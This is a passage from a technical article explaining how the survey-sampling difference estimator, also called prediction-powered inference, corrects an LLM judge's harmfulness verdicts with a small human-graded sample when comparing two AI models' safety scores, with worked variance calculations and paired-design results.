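# The difference estimator for comparing two AI models' safety scores: automated judging corrected by a small human-graded sample

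## The problem: two models, a cheap judge and a few human grades

The difference estimator is a survey-sampling method for estimating an average over a large collection when accurate measurements are expensive but cheap, error-prone ones are available for every item. The surveyor takes the cheap measurement of every item and the accurate one of a small random sample, then uses that sample to correct the average of the cheap measurements. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have studied the same estimator under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). One of its uses is testing the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this setting, the expensive measurement is a person's grade of an answer as harmful or not, and the cheap one is the verdict of another language model, called an LLM judge.

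Developers already publish scores that rely on automated grading. The trade publication eWeek reported in 2025 that OpenAI's public Safety Evaluations Hub uses an "autograder" for harmful content. Readers mostly use such scores to compare models, and the gaps are often small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a similar document, reports a score of 0.906 on extremism prompts for the new GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI described that 3.7-point gap as not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced it.

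### The comparison in symbols

Two models, A and B, each give one answer to every prompt in a pool of N test prompts. An LLM judge gives each answer a grade Z, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful. The evaluator then draws n of the N prompts at random, and people grade both models' answers to those prompts, giving each a grade H coded the same way. A model's harmful rate is the share of its N answers that people would grade harmful if they graded the whole pool.

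For each prompt, the paired difference D is model B's human grade minus model A's. It equals +1 if only B's answer is harmful, −1 if only A's is, and 0 if the two grades match. The quantity to estimate is the average of D over the pool, which equals B's harmful rate minus A's. The judge error on an answer is the human grade H minus the judge's grade Z, so it is +1 when the judge misses a harmful answer and −1 when it flags a harmless one.

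Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, analyses the same design for a single average, where a judge grades every item and people grade a random subset. Kim contrasts this with a common practice in which evaluators collect some human ratings, check that the judge agrees with them often enough, then discard the human ratings and report only the judge's results.

Treating H as the truth is a convention, because human grades depend on the grader and the rubric. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six annotators checked 90 answers against a rubric, with two annotators per answer. The judge matched the annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. The annotators' kappa with one another was within 0.05 of that, so they disagreed among themselves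 about as much as they did with the judge. Anthropic calls its grading of harmful requests "deliberately conservative". Many of the Fable 5.1 answers it flagged actively discouraged drug use but also contained procedural detail. A more lenient rubric would give a different harmful rate for the same answers. A statistical correction can bring the judge's results into line with the human standard the evaluator has chosen, but it can't determine which rubric is right.

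Human grades are scarce because they take a lot of labour. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used human graders to rate every answer for harm. In its first phase, 17 annotators produced 47,408 ratings of 2,904 answers, or about 16 per answer. At that rate, grading two models' answers to 2,000 prompts would take about 65,000 ratings, and grading their answers to a subsample of 100 prompts would take about 3,300.

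The running example uses a pool and a subsample of those sizes, with the following values.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt pool, N | 2,000 |
| Human-graded subsample, n | 100 |
| Harmful rate of each model | about 10% |
| Outcome correlation, r | 0.5 |
| Judge's true-positive rate (share of harmful answers that it flags) | 0.90 |
| Judge's false-positive rate (share of harmless answers that it flags) | 0.05 |
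| Youden index, J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) | 0.85 |

The outcome correlation r measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same prompts. If each model gives a harmful answer on exactly 10% of the 2,000 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 means that both models do so on 110 prompts, only A on 90, only B on 90, and neither on 1,710.

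### The judge alone

An evaluator could skip human grading and subtract the share of A's answers that the judge flags from the share of B's. Since the judge grades every answer in the pool, the result has no sampling error. But it is the difference in flag rates, which may not equal the difference in harmful rates. People would grade 200 of each model's 2,000 answers harmful. The judge catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 1,800 harmless answers, for a total of 270 flags, or 13.5%, when the harmful rate is 10%. The judge still matches the human grade on 94.5% of answers, so high agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the harmful rate.

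In general, the judge's flagged share equals its false-positive rate plus J times the harmful rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that only a perfect judge gives the right average at every true rate. An imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in the running example switches from overstating to understating at a harmful rate of one third, well above the rates current models show on most safety tests of this kind.

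Overstatement matters less in a comparison if it affects both models alike. When the judge has the same error rates on A and B, the false-positive rate cancels in the subtraction, and the measured gap is J times the true gap. A real difference of 3 points would appear as 2.55, which is too small but has the correct sign.

The serious problem is differential error, meaning that the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose B tends to refuse and then add cautious safety advice, which raises the judge's false-positive rate to 0.08 on B's answers, compared with 0.05 on A's. The judge then flags 16.2% of B's answers and 13.5% of A's, a gap of 2.7 points, even though the two models are equally harmful by the human standard. The evaluator can't detect this error from the judge's verdicts alone. Such errors can even reverse a comparison, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge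 Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found with two models that answered biology questions.

Choosing the judge more carefully reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 240 judge designs that varied the prompt, the rating scale and the underlying model, and 67% of them gave ratings of sentiment or toxicity that differed significantly from the human ones. According to the paper, a ranking of models based on a single judge design can largely reflect that design. Combining three judges built on different models cut the average deviation by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

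### People alone

The evaluator could instead ignore the judge and average D over the 100 human-graded prompts. Random selection makes this estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over all the subsamples the evaluator might have drawn equals the true pool difference. The estimate from any single subsample can still be far off, and three standard terms describe by how much. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error over repeated random draws. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, usually 1.96 standard errors on either side, built so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value.

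Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions. The variance of D is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which here equals r times the variance of one model's grades. A grade that equals 1 on 10% of prompts has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance of D, or paired variance, is therefore

0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09.

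Dividing by n gives the variance of the average over 100 prompts. One adjustment remains, the finite-population correction 1 − n/N, which allows for the fact that the subsample already covers 5% of the pool. The standard error is the square root of the result:

√(0.09/100 × (1 − 100/2,000)) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval thus extends 5.7 points to either side of the estimate. Even if B is 3 points worse and the subsample shows exactly that difference, the interval runs from −2.7 to +8.7, so the evaluator cannot tell which model is safer. D differs from zero on only 180 of the 2,000 prompts in the example, so a subsample of 100 contains about nine prompts that distinguish the models, and the comparison depends on how those nine split.

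Miller also gives a planning formula. If a test has a 5% risk of declaring a gap where none exists, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 100 human-graded prompts, 2.8 standard errors is 8.2 points, which is nearly as large as the harmful rate itself. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point gap, people would have to grade both models' answers to about 560 of the 2,000 prompts, or more than 1,100 answers.

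### This pool, or prompts like these

The figures for human grading so far are for the difference on this pool of 2,000 prompts and the answers that the two models happened to give. An evaluator may want to make a broader claim, such as that B is more harmful on requests of this kind in general. Miller treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, so the quantity to estimate is the difference over that larger set.

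*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a closely related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the broader universe of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The pool difference is narrower than a difference in benchmark accuracy because it also holds the answers fixed, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently on another run.

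Kim's variance formula for the difference over the wider population has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain if people graded the entire pool, and the second is the uncertainty from grading only some of it. In the running example, without a judge, these are 0.09/2,000 and 0.09 × (1/100 − 1/2,000). They sum to 0.09/100, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the pool difference. The two standard errors are close because people graded only 100 prompts, and the gap widens as they grade more. If they graded all 2,000, the pool difference would be known exactly, but the difference over the wider population would still have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

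The same reasoning applies to the judge. Its verdicts on the pool contain no sampling error, but when they are used to estimate its verdicts on the wider population, the standard error is about 0.9 points, assuming that it errs independently on the two models' answers. This is roughly a third of the human-only standard error, but such precision can mislead when the judge is biased. In the case of differential error above, where the models are equally harmful, the judge-only estimate of 2.7 points would have a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 4.6. Because the interval excludes zero, the evaluator would confidently report a difference that does not exist. More prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

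The choice of prompt pool also affects how far a result generalises. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it built its production benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A difference between two models on such a pool may generalise to other hard prompts, but is unlikely to generalise to everyday use. OpenAI adds that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. Both models therefore need to be tested on the same prompts and scored by the same judge.

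The standard errors for the wider population also assume that the prompts are independent draws. A pool that contains one request in several languages, or many questions about one text, carries less information than the same number of independent prompts. Miller found that allowing for such groups multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on a multilingual mathematics test and by 3.05 on a reading test.

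### Using both

The difference estimator averages the judge's verdicts on all 2,000 prompts and adds the mean judge error from the human-graded subsample. A tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, lambda, chosen to minimize the variance. The natural measure of success is the efficiency factor, tau, which is how many times larger a human-only sample would have to be to match the tuned estimator's precision. With a tau of 2, the tuned estimator would be as precise with 100 human-graded prompts as a human-only estimate with 200.

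Two features of the comparison make it uncertain how large tau is in practice. The first is that one judge grades both models' answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that causes an error on A's answer may also cause one on B's. The error correlation, r_eps, measures this tendency. It is the correlation across prompts between the judge's noise on the two answers, where noise is what remains of a verdict after removing its linear dependence on the human grade. These shared errors may cancel when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's, or they may reduce the gain. The second feature is the small size of the subsample. A hundred prompts contain about ten harmful answers from each model, and the evaluator must estimate both the judge's average error and lambda from those few cases and the false alarms among the rest. It is unclear whether a correction based on so little data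 still makes the estimate better than human grading alone.

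## The difference estimator for one model

Suppose the evaluator wants only model A's harmful rate. Survey statisticians use capital letters for averages over the whole population and lowercase letters for averages over the sample. Here, H̄ is the harmful rate across all 2,000 answers, and Z̄ is the share of those answers that the judge flags. Among the 100 human-graded answers, h̄ is the share that people grade harmful, and z̄ is the share that the judge flags.

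### Adding the average judge error

The judge error e on an answer is H − Z, so the human grade always equals the verdict plus the error. Averaging over the pool gives

H̄ = Z̄ + Ē,

where Ē is the average judge error in the pool. The evaluator knows Z̄, because the judge graded every answer, but could learn Ē only by having people grade every answer too. The subsample supplies an estimate of it, ē = h̄ − z̄. The difference estimator puts that estimate in place of Ē:

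estimated harmful rate = Z̄ + (h̄ − z̄).

The table shows the pool in the running example and one subsample the evaluator might draw from it. The evaluator sees the whole right-hand column but only the total number of flags in the pool, 270.

| Type of answer | Pool | Subsample |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, judge flags it | 180 | 11 |
| Harmful, judge misses it | 20 | 1 |
| Harmless, judge flags it | 90 | 6 |
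| Harmless, judge passes it | 1,710 | 82 |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 |

People grade 12 of the 100 answers harmful, so the human-only estimate is 12%. The judge flags 17 of the same answers, so the average judge error (human grade minus judge grade) is −5 points. Adding this to the judge's 13.5% for the whole pool gives an estimate of 8.5%.

The same formula can be written as h̄ + (Z̄ − z̄), which starts from the human result and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust for an unrepresentative subsample. The judge flags 17% of the subsample but only 13.5% of the pool, which suggests that the subsample has a higher proportion of harmful answers than the pool. The estimator therefore lowers the human result by 3.5 percentage points.

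Here the adjustment goes in the right direction but too far. The true rate is 10%, so the estimate goes from 2 points too high to 1.5 points too low. The subsample has 3.5 more flags than a perfectly representative one would, with 2 of the extra flags on harmful answers and 1.5 on harmless ones. The difference estimator treats all 3.5 as harmful answers, which the tuned estimator is designed to correct.

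### Unbiased for any judge

Over repeated draws, the overshoots and undershoots of the difference estimator cancel exactly. To see why, let Iᵢ equal 1 if prompt i enters the subsample and 0 if it does not. The average judge error in the subsample is then the sum of Iᵢeᵢ over the whole pool, divided by n. Under simple random sampling every prompt has the same chance, n/N, of selection, so the average value of Iᵢ over all possible draws is n/N. The average value of ē is therefore

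(1/n) × Σ (n/N) eᵢ = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ = Ē.

Since Z̄ is the same in every draw, the estimator's average value is Z̄ + Ē, which is H̄.

This proof does not depend on the quality of the judge or require a large sample. A judge that tossed a coin would still give an unbiased estimate, though a very imprecise one. If a judge flagged every answer, Z̄ and z̄ would both equal 1 and cancel, leaving the human-only result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also prove that the estimator is unbiased at every sample size for yes/no verdicts from an LLM judge.

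The proof requires that the judge's verdicts not depend on which prompts the evaluator draws. An evaluator can easily break this condition by rewriting the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 100 human grades, and then using the same 100 grades for the correction. The judge will make fewer errors on those answers than on the rest of the pool, so the correction will be too small. The evaluator can avoid this by developing the judge on other answers or by splitting the graded ones. Zrnic and Candès developed a version of the second approach in 2024, called cross-prediction-powered inference.

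Changing the judge partway through grading causes a similar problem. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that companies often update their LLMs without notice. If the old version grades the subsample and the new one grades the remaining answers, the errors that people find in the subsample no longer represent those in the pool. The evaluator should record the judge's exact version and have it grade both sets of answers in one run.

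The human-graded answers must also be drawn at random. If people grade the answers that look most worrying, or those that arrived first, ē estimates the judge's average error on such answers only. An evaluator can give some answers a higher chance of selection, as in stratified sampling, but must then weight the errors to account for it.

### The variance depends on the spread of the errors

Z̄ is a fixed number, so all the chance error in the difference estimator comes from ē. The estimator's variance is therefore the variance of ē, which is an average over a random sample.

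Write dᵢ for eᵢ − Ē, the amount by which one judge error differs from the pool average. The chance error of ē is the sum of Iᵢdᵢ divided by n. Each Iᵢ has variance (n/N)(1 − n/N). Any two of them have a small negative covariance, −(n/N)(1 − n/N)/(N − 1), because selecting one prompt leaves fewer places for the others. The dᵢ sum to zero, so their products over all ordered pairs of different prompts sum to −Σdᵢ². Collecting the terms gives

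variance = (1 − n/N) × Sₑ²/n, where Sₑ² = Σ(eᵢ − Ē)²/(N − 1).

Sₑ² is the variance of the judge errors across the pool. The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction, which is 0.95 in the running example. The human-only estimate has the same formula with the variance of the human grades, Var(H), in place of Sₑ².

The average error Ē enters the formula only as the point from which deviations are measured. If a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and rates every one exactly 0.2 too high, the judge-only estimate will be 20 points too high, but a single human grade is enough to make the corrected estimate exact. The correction becomes uncertain when the error varies from one answer to the next, because the average error over the 100 human-graded answers may then differ from the average over all 2,000.

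A judge that gives yes/no verdicts can't be wrong by a constant 0.2. Each of its errors is −1, 0 or +1, and the square of a nonzero error is always 1, so to a very close approximation

Sₑ² = share of wrong verdicts − Ē².

The judge in the running example is wrong on 110 of 2,000 answers, or 5.5%, and its average error is −3.5 points. The error variance is 0.055 − 0.035² ≈ 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the human grades. Chen and colleagues give the same expression in terms of the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. With 100 human-graded answers, the standard error is

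√(0.054/100 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for people alone.

Suppose another judge also makes 110 errors, but 55 are misses and 55 are false alarms. It flags exactly 200 answers, so its uncorrected average is right, while the judge in the running example overstates the harmful rate by 3.5 points. The correction removes this advantage, and the balanced judge's error variance is 0.055, slightly higher than the other judge's 0.054. An evaluator who plans to apply the correction should therefore not prefer a judge merely because it flags the right share of answers.

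### When the judge makes the estimate worse

The difference estimator can be less precise than human grading alone. The variance of H − Z is

Var(H) + Var(Z) − 2 Cov(H, Z),

where Cov(H, Z) is the covariance between the human grade and the verdict. Using the judge adds the variance of its verdicts and removes twice their covariance with the human grades. The estimator is worse than the human-only mean whenever Var(Z) is larger than 2 Cov(H, Z).

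Even a moderately inaccurate judge can make the difference estimator less precise than the human grades alone. If the true-positive rate stays at 0.90 but the false-positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the judge flags 22.5% of the pool. The error variance rises to 0.129, compared with 0.09 for the human grades, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. The standard error with 100 graded answers is then 3.5 points. At a harmful rate of 10% and this true-positive rate, the judge improves precision only if its false-positive rate is below about 9.5%.

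Such losses also occur with real data. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, 2024), a computer-vision paper, used the difference estimator to measure an image classifier's accuracy on 34 tasks, with a larger classifier supplying the automated predictions. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the estimator's mean squared error was 46% lower than that of the plain average of the labelled sample. But it was higher on 11 of the 34 tasks, and 82% higher on one, which concerned the vertical position of a simple shape. The larger classifier was poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave did not match how often it was right. After it was calibrated on other labelled images, the estimator was still worse than the plain average on only three tasks, by at most 6%.

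### The tuned estimator

Calibration changes the predictions before they enter the estimator. A simpler remedy leaves the verdicts alone and reduces their influence. The tuned estimator multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ (lambda):

estimated harmful rate = h̄ + λ(Z̄ − z̄).

A weight of 0 gives the human-only mean and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. For any λ fixed in advance the estimate is unbiased, because z̄ equals Z̄ on average over repeated draws. Its variance is

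(1 − n/N)/n × [Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, Z) + λ² Var(Z)].

The expression in square brackets is a quadratic in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

λ = Cov(H, Z)/Var(Z).

This is the slope of the regression line that predicts the human grade from the verdict. For yes/no verdicts, it equals the harmful rate among flagged answers minus the harmful rate among unflagged ones. In the running example, 180 of the 270 flagged answers are harmful and 20 of the 1,730 unflagged ones are, so λ = 0.667 − 0.012 ≈ 0.655. Each extra flag in the subsample therefore raises the expected number of harmful answers by about 0.655. For the subsample in the table, the tuned estimate is 12 − 0.655 × 3.5 ≈ 9.7%, which is closer to the true 10% than either the human-only 12% or the difference estimator's 8.5%.

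Putting the best λ back into the variance leaves Var(H) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the human grade and the verdict. The tuned estimator therefore reduces the variance by the factor 1/(1 − ρ²). In the running example Cov(H, Z) is 0.0765 and Var(Z) is 0.1168, so

ρ² = 0.0765²/(0.09 × 0.1168) ≈ 0.557, and 1/(1 − 0.557) ≈ 2.26.

| Estimator | Weight λ | Variance per graded answer | Standard error, n = 100 | Variance reduction factor |
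|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 0.090 | 2.9 points | 1 |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 0.054 | 2.3 points | 1.67 |
| Tuned estimator | 0.655 | 0.040 | 1.9 points | 2.26 |

When the pool is very large, this factor equals the efficiency factor τ (tau), so an estimate using 100 graded answers would be as precise as one from a human-only sample of 226. In a pool of 2,000, the equivalent human-only sample is about 212, because a larger sample covers more of the pool and the finite-population correction therefore reduces its variance more.

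With the best weight, even the careless judge is useful. At its false-positive rate of 0.15, λ falls to 0.39 and the factor is 1.41. The untuned estimator was worse than using no judge at this rate. A judge with ρ = 0 gets a weight of zero. If a judge were wrong on every answer, its best weight would be −1 and the tuned estimate would be exact, because the evaluator could reverse each verdict.

The factor rises slowly at first. It is only 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 but reaches 5.3 at 0.9. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) note in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* that halving the number of human grades requires a correlation of at least 0.707. The judge in the running example is barely above that level, at 0.746, even though it agrees with people on 94.5% of answers, because most of that agreement is on harmless answers. The balanced judge, with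 55 misses and 55 false alarms, has the same agreement rate but a correlation of only 0.694 and a factor of 1.93. It misses more than a quarter of the harmful answers, so its verdicts are less informative about which answers are harmful.

Noise in the human grades also limits the gain. Chaganty and colleagues' formula for the saving separates the real variation in quality between answers from the variation between graders of the same answer. The two were about equal when people rated the overall quality of machine-written summaries, so even an automatic metric that tracked true quality perfectly could at most have halved the number of ratings needed. The metrics of the time reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7–13%. In the running example, H is the grade that people gave, so the correlation of 0.746 already includes the effect of any inconsistency among graders. A clearer rubric could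 raise that correlation without changing the judge.

When the judge gives yes/no verdicts, a more elaborate method cannot give a more precise estimate from the same data. The verdicts divide the answers into two groups, and the best prediction of an answer's human grade is the harmful rate in its group. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the regression line already makes these predictions. Chen and colleagues use this fact to prove that, in large samples, the tuned estimator reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. If the judge gave scores from 1 to 10, a curve could fit the human grades better than a line, so a more flexible method might give a more precise estimate.

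Chen and colleagues also compare the difference estimator with an older correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and recommended for LLM judges by Lee, Zeng and colleagues. This correction subtracts the judge's false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the Youden index. The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from the human-graded answers, and dividing by a number below 1 magnifies the errors in those estimates. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction always has a higher large-sample variance than the difference estimator. With a very large pool and the judge of the running example, its variance is 0.072 divided by the number of graded answers. The corresponding numerator is 0.054 for the difference estimator and 0.040 for the tuned one.

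All these figures for the tuned estimator assume that the evaluator knows the best λ. In practice the evaluator must estimate it from the human-graded subsample, which makes the estimator somewhat less accurate when that subsample is small.

### From survey sampling to PPI

Survey statisticians worked out this theory decades before LLMs existed. William Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1953), which became a standard textbook on the subject, covers the formula h̄ + λ(Z̄ − z̄) in different notation in its chapter on regression estimators. The chapter includes the case where the surveyor chooses the slope λ in advance. Setting λ = 1 gives the difference estimator.

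In one of the book's exercises, an experienced farmer estimates by eye the weight of the fruit on each of 200 peach trees, for a total of 11,600 pounds. Pickers then weigh the fruit from ten randomly chosen trees and find 543 pounds, where the farmer had estimated 569. The farmer overestimated by an average of 2.6 pounds per tree, or 520 pounds over the whole orchard, so the corrected total is 11,080 pounds. Because the farmer's errors vary little from tree to tree, the standard error of this total is only about 150 pounds, compared with about 650 for an estimate based on the ten weighed trees alone. The farmer's estimates correspond to the judge's verdicts, and the weighings to the human grades.

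Cochran devotes another chapter to double sampling, in which the surveyor takes the cheap measurement on a large first sample and the expensive one on a smaller second sample. Surveyors use it when they cannot take even the cheap measurement on the whole population. The same is true for an evaluator who regards the 2,000 prompts as a sample from a wider population.

Cassel, Särndal and Wretman extended the theory in a 1976 paper on generalized difference estimation. Mozer cites this paper as the source of the difference estimator, although survey statisticians already knew the simple form, in which every unit has the same chance of selection. The approach is usually called model-assisted estimation, after the 1992 textbook *Model Assisted Survey Sampling* by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman. A statistical model predicts the expensive measurement for every unit, but the validity of the estimate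 depends on random sampling, so a poor model makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formulas in other ways. In 2018 Chaganty and colleagues used the tuned estimator to evaluate systems that summarize articles and answer questions. They took it from the literature on control variates, a technique for making computer simulations more precise. In 2023 Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in the journal *Science*, and called the average judge error the "rectifier". Later that year, in *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic added the weight λ because the original method could give wider confidence intervals than the labelled data alone. They briefly mention survey sampling, as a field whose techniques "are limited to simple estimands and do not use machine learning".

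Mozer disputes that account by comparing the formulas. For an average, the PPI estimator and the difference estimator are identical term by term. PPI++ has the same formula as the generalized regression (GREG) estimator of survey sampling, with λ as the regression coefficient. Mozer also cites survey statisticians who already use modern prediction methods. Fogliato had already stated the basic equivalence for averages in 2024, but Mozer's 2026 paper works out its consequences in detail. Evaluators can use the survey literature's variance formulas and its methods for choosing which answers to grade. PPI's own contribution is mostly to extend the correction to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients and to provide convenient software.

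The two traditions also differ in what they usually estimate. Survey sampling treats the pool as fixed, so the only randomness is in the choice of the subsample. PPI treats the pool as a random sample from a wider population, which makes Z̄ uncertain too. If the human-graded prompts are separate from the N prompts that only the judge grades, the variance of the difference estimator is

Sₑ²/n + Var(Z)/N.

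When the graded prompts come from the pool itself, Kim's two-part formula gives the variance for the wider population as the fixed-pool variance plus Var(H)/N. Mozer's approximation for this case uses Var(Z) in place of Var(H). In the running example, where the graded prompts do come from the pool, the standard error is 2.26 points for the fixed pool and 2.36 for the wider population, or 2.39 by Mozer's approximation. Mozer considers such differences negligible when n is in the hundreds and N in the thousands or more. An evaluator should still state whether an interval is for the fixed pool or the wider population.

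Separate sets also change the value of λ that PPI software reports. If Z̄ is the judge's average over only the 1,900 ungraded answers, the best weight is 0.95 × 0.655 ≈ 0.62. The estimate stays the same because the gap between the two judge averages grows by a factor of 1/0.95, which offsets the smaller weight.

For a single model, PPI and survey sampling give the same estimate. With two models, the evaluator must also decide whether to compute one correction for both or a separate one for each. Mozer shows that sharing a correction between groups can bias the comparison.

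## Comparing two models: pair the prompts and correct each model separately

To compare two models, the evaluator applies the single-model formula to differences. For each prompt, the paired difference in human grades is D = H_B − H_A, and the difference in the judge's verdicts is G = Z_B − Z_A. The judge's verdicts give G for all 2,000 prompts in the pool. To get D for the 100 sampled prompts, people must grade both models' answers to each one.

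### The paired estimator

In the same notation as before, the estimator is

estimated gap = Ḡ + (d̄ − ḡ).

An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so the terms can be regrouped by model:

estimated gap = [Z̄_B + (h̄_B − z̄_B)] − [Z̄_A + (h̄_A − z̄_A)].

Each bracket is the difference estimator for one model, so correcting the judge's gap gives the same number as correcting each model's harmful rate separately and then subtracting.

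The table shows both methods applied to the earlier case of differential error, where the models are equally harmful but the judge wrongly flags more of B's answers. The subsample is one the evaluator could plausibly draw.

| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole pool | 13.5% | 16.2% | 2.7 points |
| People, subsample | 12% | 13% | 1 point |
| Judge, subsample | 17% | 20% | 3 points |
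| Average judge error, subsample | −5 points | −7 points | −2 points |
| Corrected estimate | 8.5% | 9.2% | 0.7 points |

In the human-graded subsample, the judge overstates the gap between the models by 2 points. Subtracting this error from the judge's estimated gap of 2.7 points leaves 0.7, much closer to the true gap of zero.

The earlier proof of unbiasedness and the variance formula both still hold with D − G in place of H − Z. The estimator is unbiased even if the judge treats the two models differently, because the subsample measures the judge's average error on each. The variance formula now contains the variance across prompts of the judge's error on B minus its error on A, which depends on how often the judge makes the same mistake on both answers.

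The two routes give the same estimate, but an evaluator can still get the confidence interval wrong by computing a standard error for each model and combining them as if the two estimates were independent. Both estimates come from the same prompts, so it is safer to calculate D − G for each graded prompt and use the spread of those values.

The tuned estimator becomes d̄ + λ(Ḡ − ḡ), and the best weight λ is Cov(D, G)/Var(G). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives this estimator for comparing translation systems. The estimator equals the difference between two separately tuned rates only if both models use the same λ. Software that tunes each model separately will usually choose two different weights. The resulting gap is still unbiased for fixed weights, but each weight minimises the variance of one model's rate, not the variance of the gap.

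### The same prompts or different ones

People could instead grade A's answers to one random set of 100 prompts and B's answers to another. This also takes 200 grades and gives an unbiased estimate, but it loses precision when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, because a set with unusually many difficult prompts raises only one model's estimated failure rate.

With human grades and no judge, using different prompts for the two models raises the variance of the gap by twice the covariance between their grades, divided by n. In the running example that covariance is 0.045, so the variance per graded prompt doubles from 0.09 to 0.18, and the standard error rises from 2.9 to 4.1 points. People would have to grade about twice as many answers to make up for it.

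Gao and colleagues point out that we can't tell from theory alone whether pairing is still better once a judge is involved, because that depends on several correlations in the data. They tested it on six datasets from the annual evaluations of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which used unpaired designs from 2020 to 2023 and paired ones in 2024 and 2025. Each dataset contains 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, translations by 11 to 17 systems, and human scores for the translations. It also has scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics, which serve as the judge. For every pair of systems, they estimated how much the variance would increase if people scored different texts for each system.

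| Dataset | Increase, people only | Increase, people and metric |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 128% | 111% |
| 2022 English–Russian | 181% | 167% |
| 2022 Chinese–English | 128% | 102% |
| 2023 English–Chinese | 16% | 11% |
| 2023 Japanese–English | 18% | 12% |
| 2024 Czech–Ukrainian | 56% | 33% |

These are averages, but unpairing nearly always raised the variance. With a metric, it did so in every combination of systems and metric on four of the datasets, and in 92% and 97% of combinations on the other two.

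The size of the benefit varied much more. If two systems' scores are equally variable and have correlation r, unpairing the human scores raises the variance by r/(1 − r). An increase of 128% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and an increase of 16% to about 0.14. The running example's outcome correlation of 0.5 would give an increase of 100%, towards the upper end of the WMT range. Pairing would help little if the two models failed on unrelated prompts, and would hurt only if one model tended to succeed where the other failed.

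Pairing helped less when the estimate used a metric, because the metrics correlated less with the differences between systems' human scores (0.17 to 0.25 on average) than with the human scores of a single system (0.27 to 0.43 on average, depending on the dataset). The metrics probably reflect, in part, how hard a text is for every system to translate. That information improves an estimate for one system, but in a paired comparison, subtracting the scores already removes the effect of shared difficulty. A judge that measures one model's harmful rate well may therefore contribute less to a comparison. How much it improves the comparison depends on the correlation between D and G, which the evaluator should calculate directly.

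The same study tested how often the corrected intervals contain the true gap between two systems. For each pair, the researchers treated the gap in the full set of human scores as the true gap, then drew 1,000 random samples at each sample size. Each sample had 20 to 200 human-scored texts and another 800 scored only by the metric. One metric, GEMBA, uses an LLM. Intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, and only about 30% contained the true gap, instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

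### One correction for both models

An evaluator with 200 graded answers should not pool them to calculate a single average judge error. The pooled average looks more reliable because it rests on twice as many grades as either model's own correction. Mozer shows why it fails, using the example of a randomised experiment in which an LLM scores essays from a treated group and a control group, and the same argument applies to two models.

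Call the pooled correction c. The two estimates are Z̄_A + c and Z̄_B + c, and subtracting one from the other gives

(Z̄_B + c) − (Z̄_A + c) = Z̄_B − Z̄_A.

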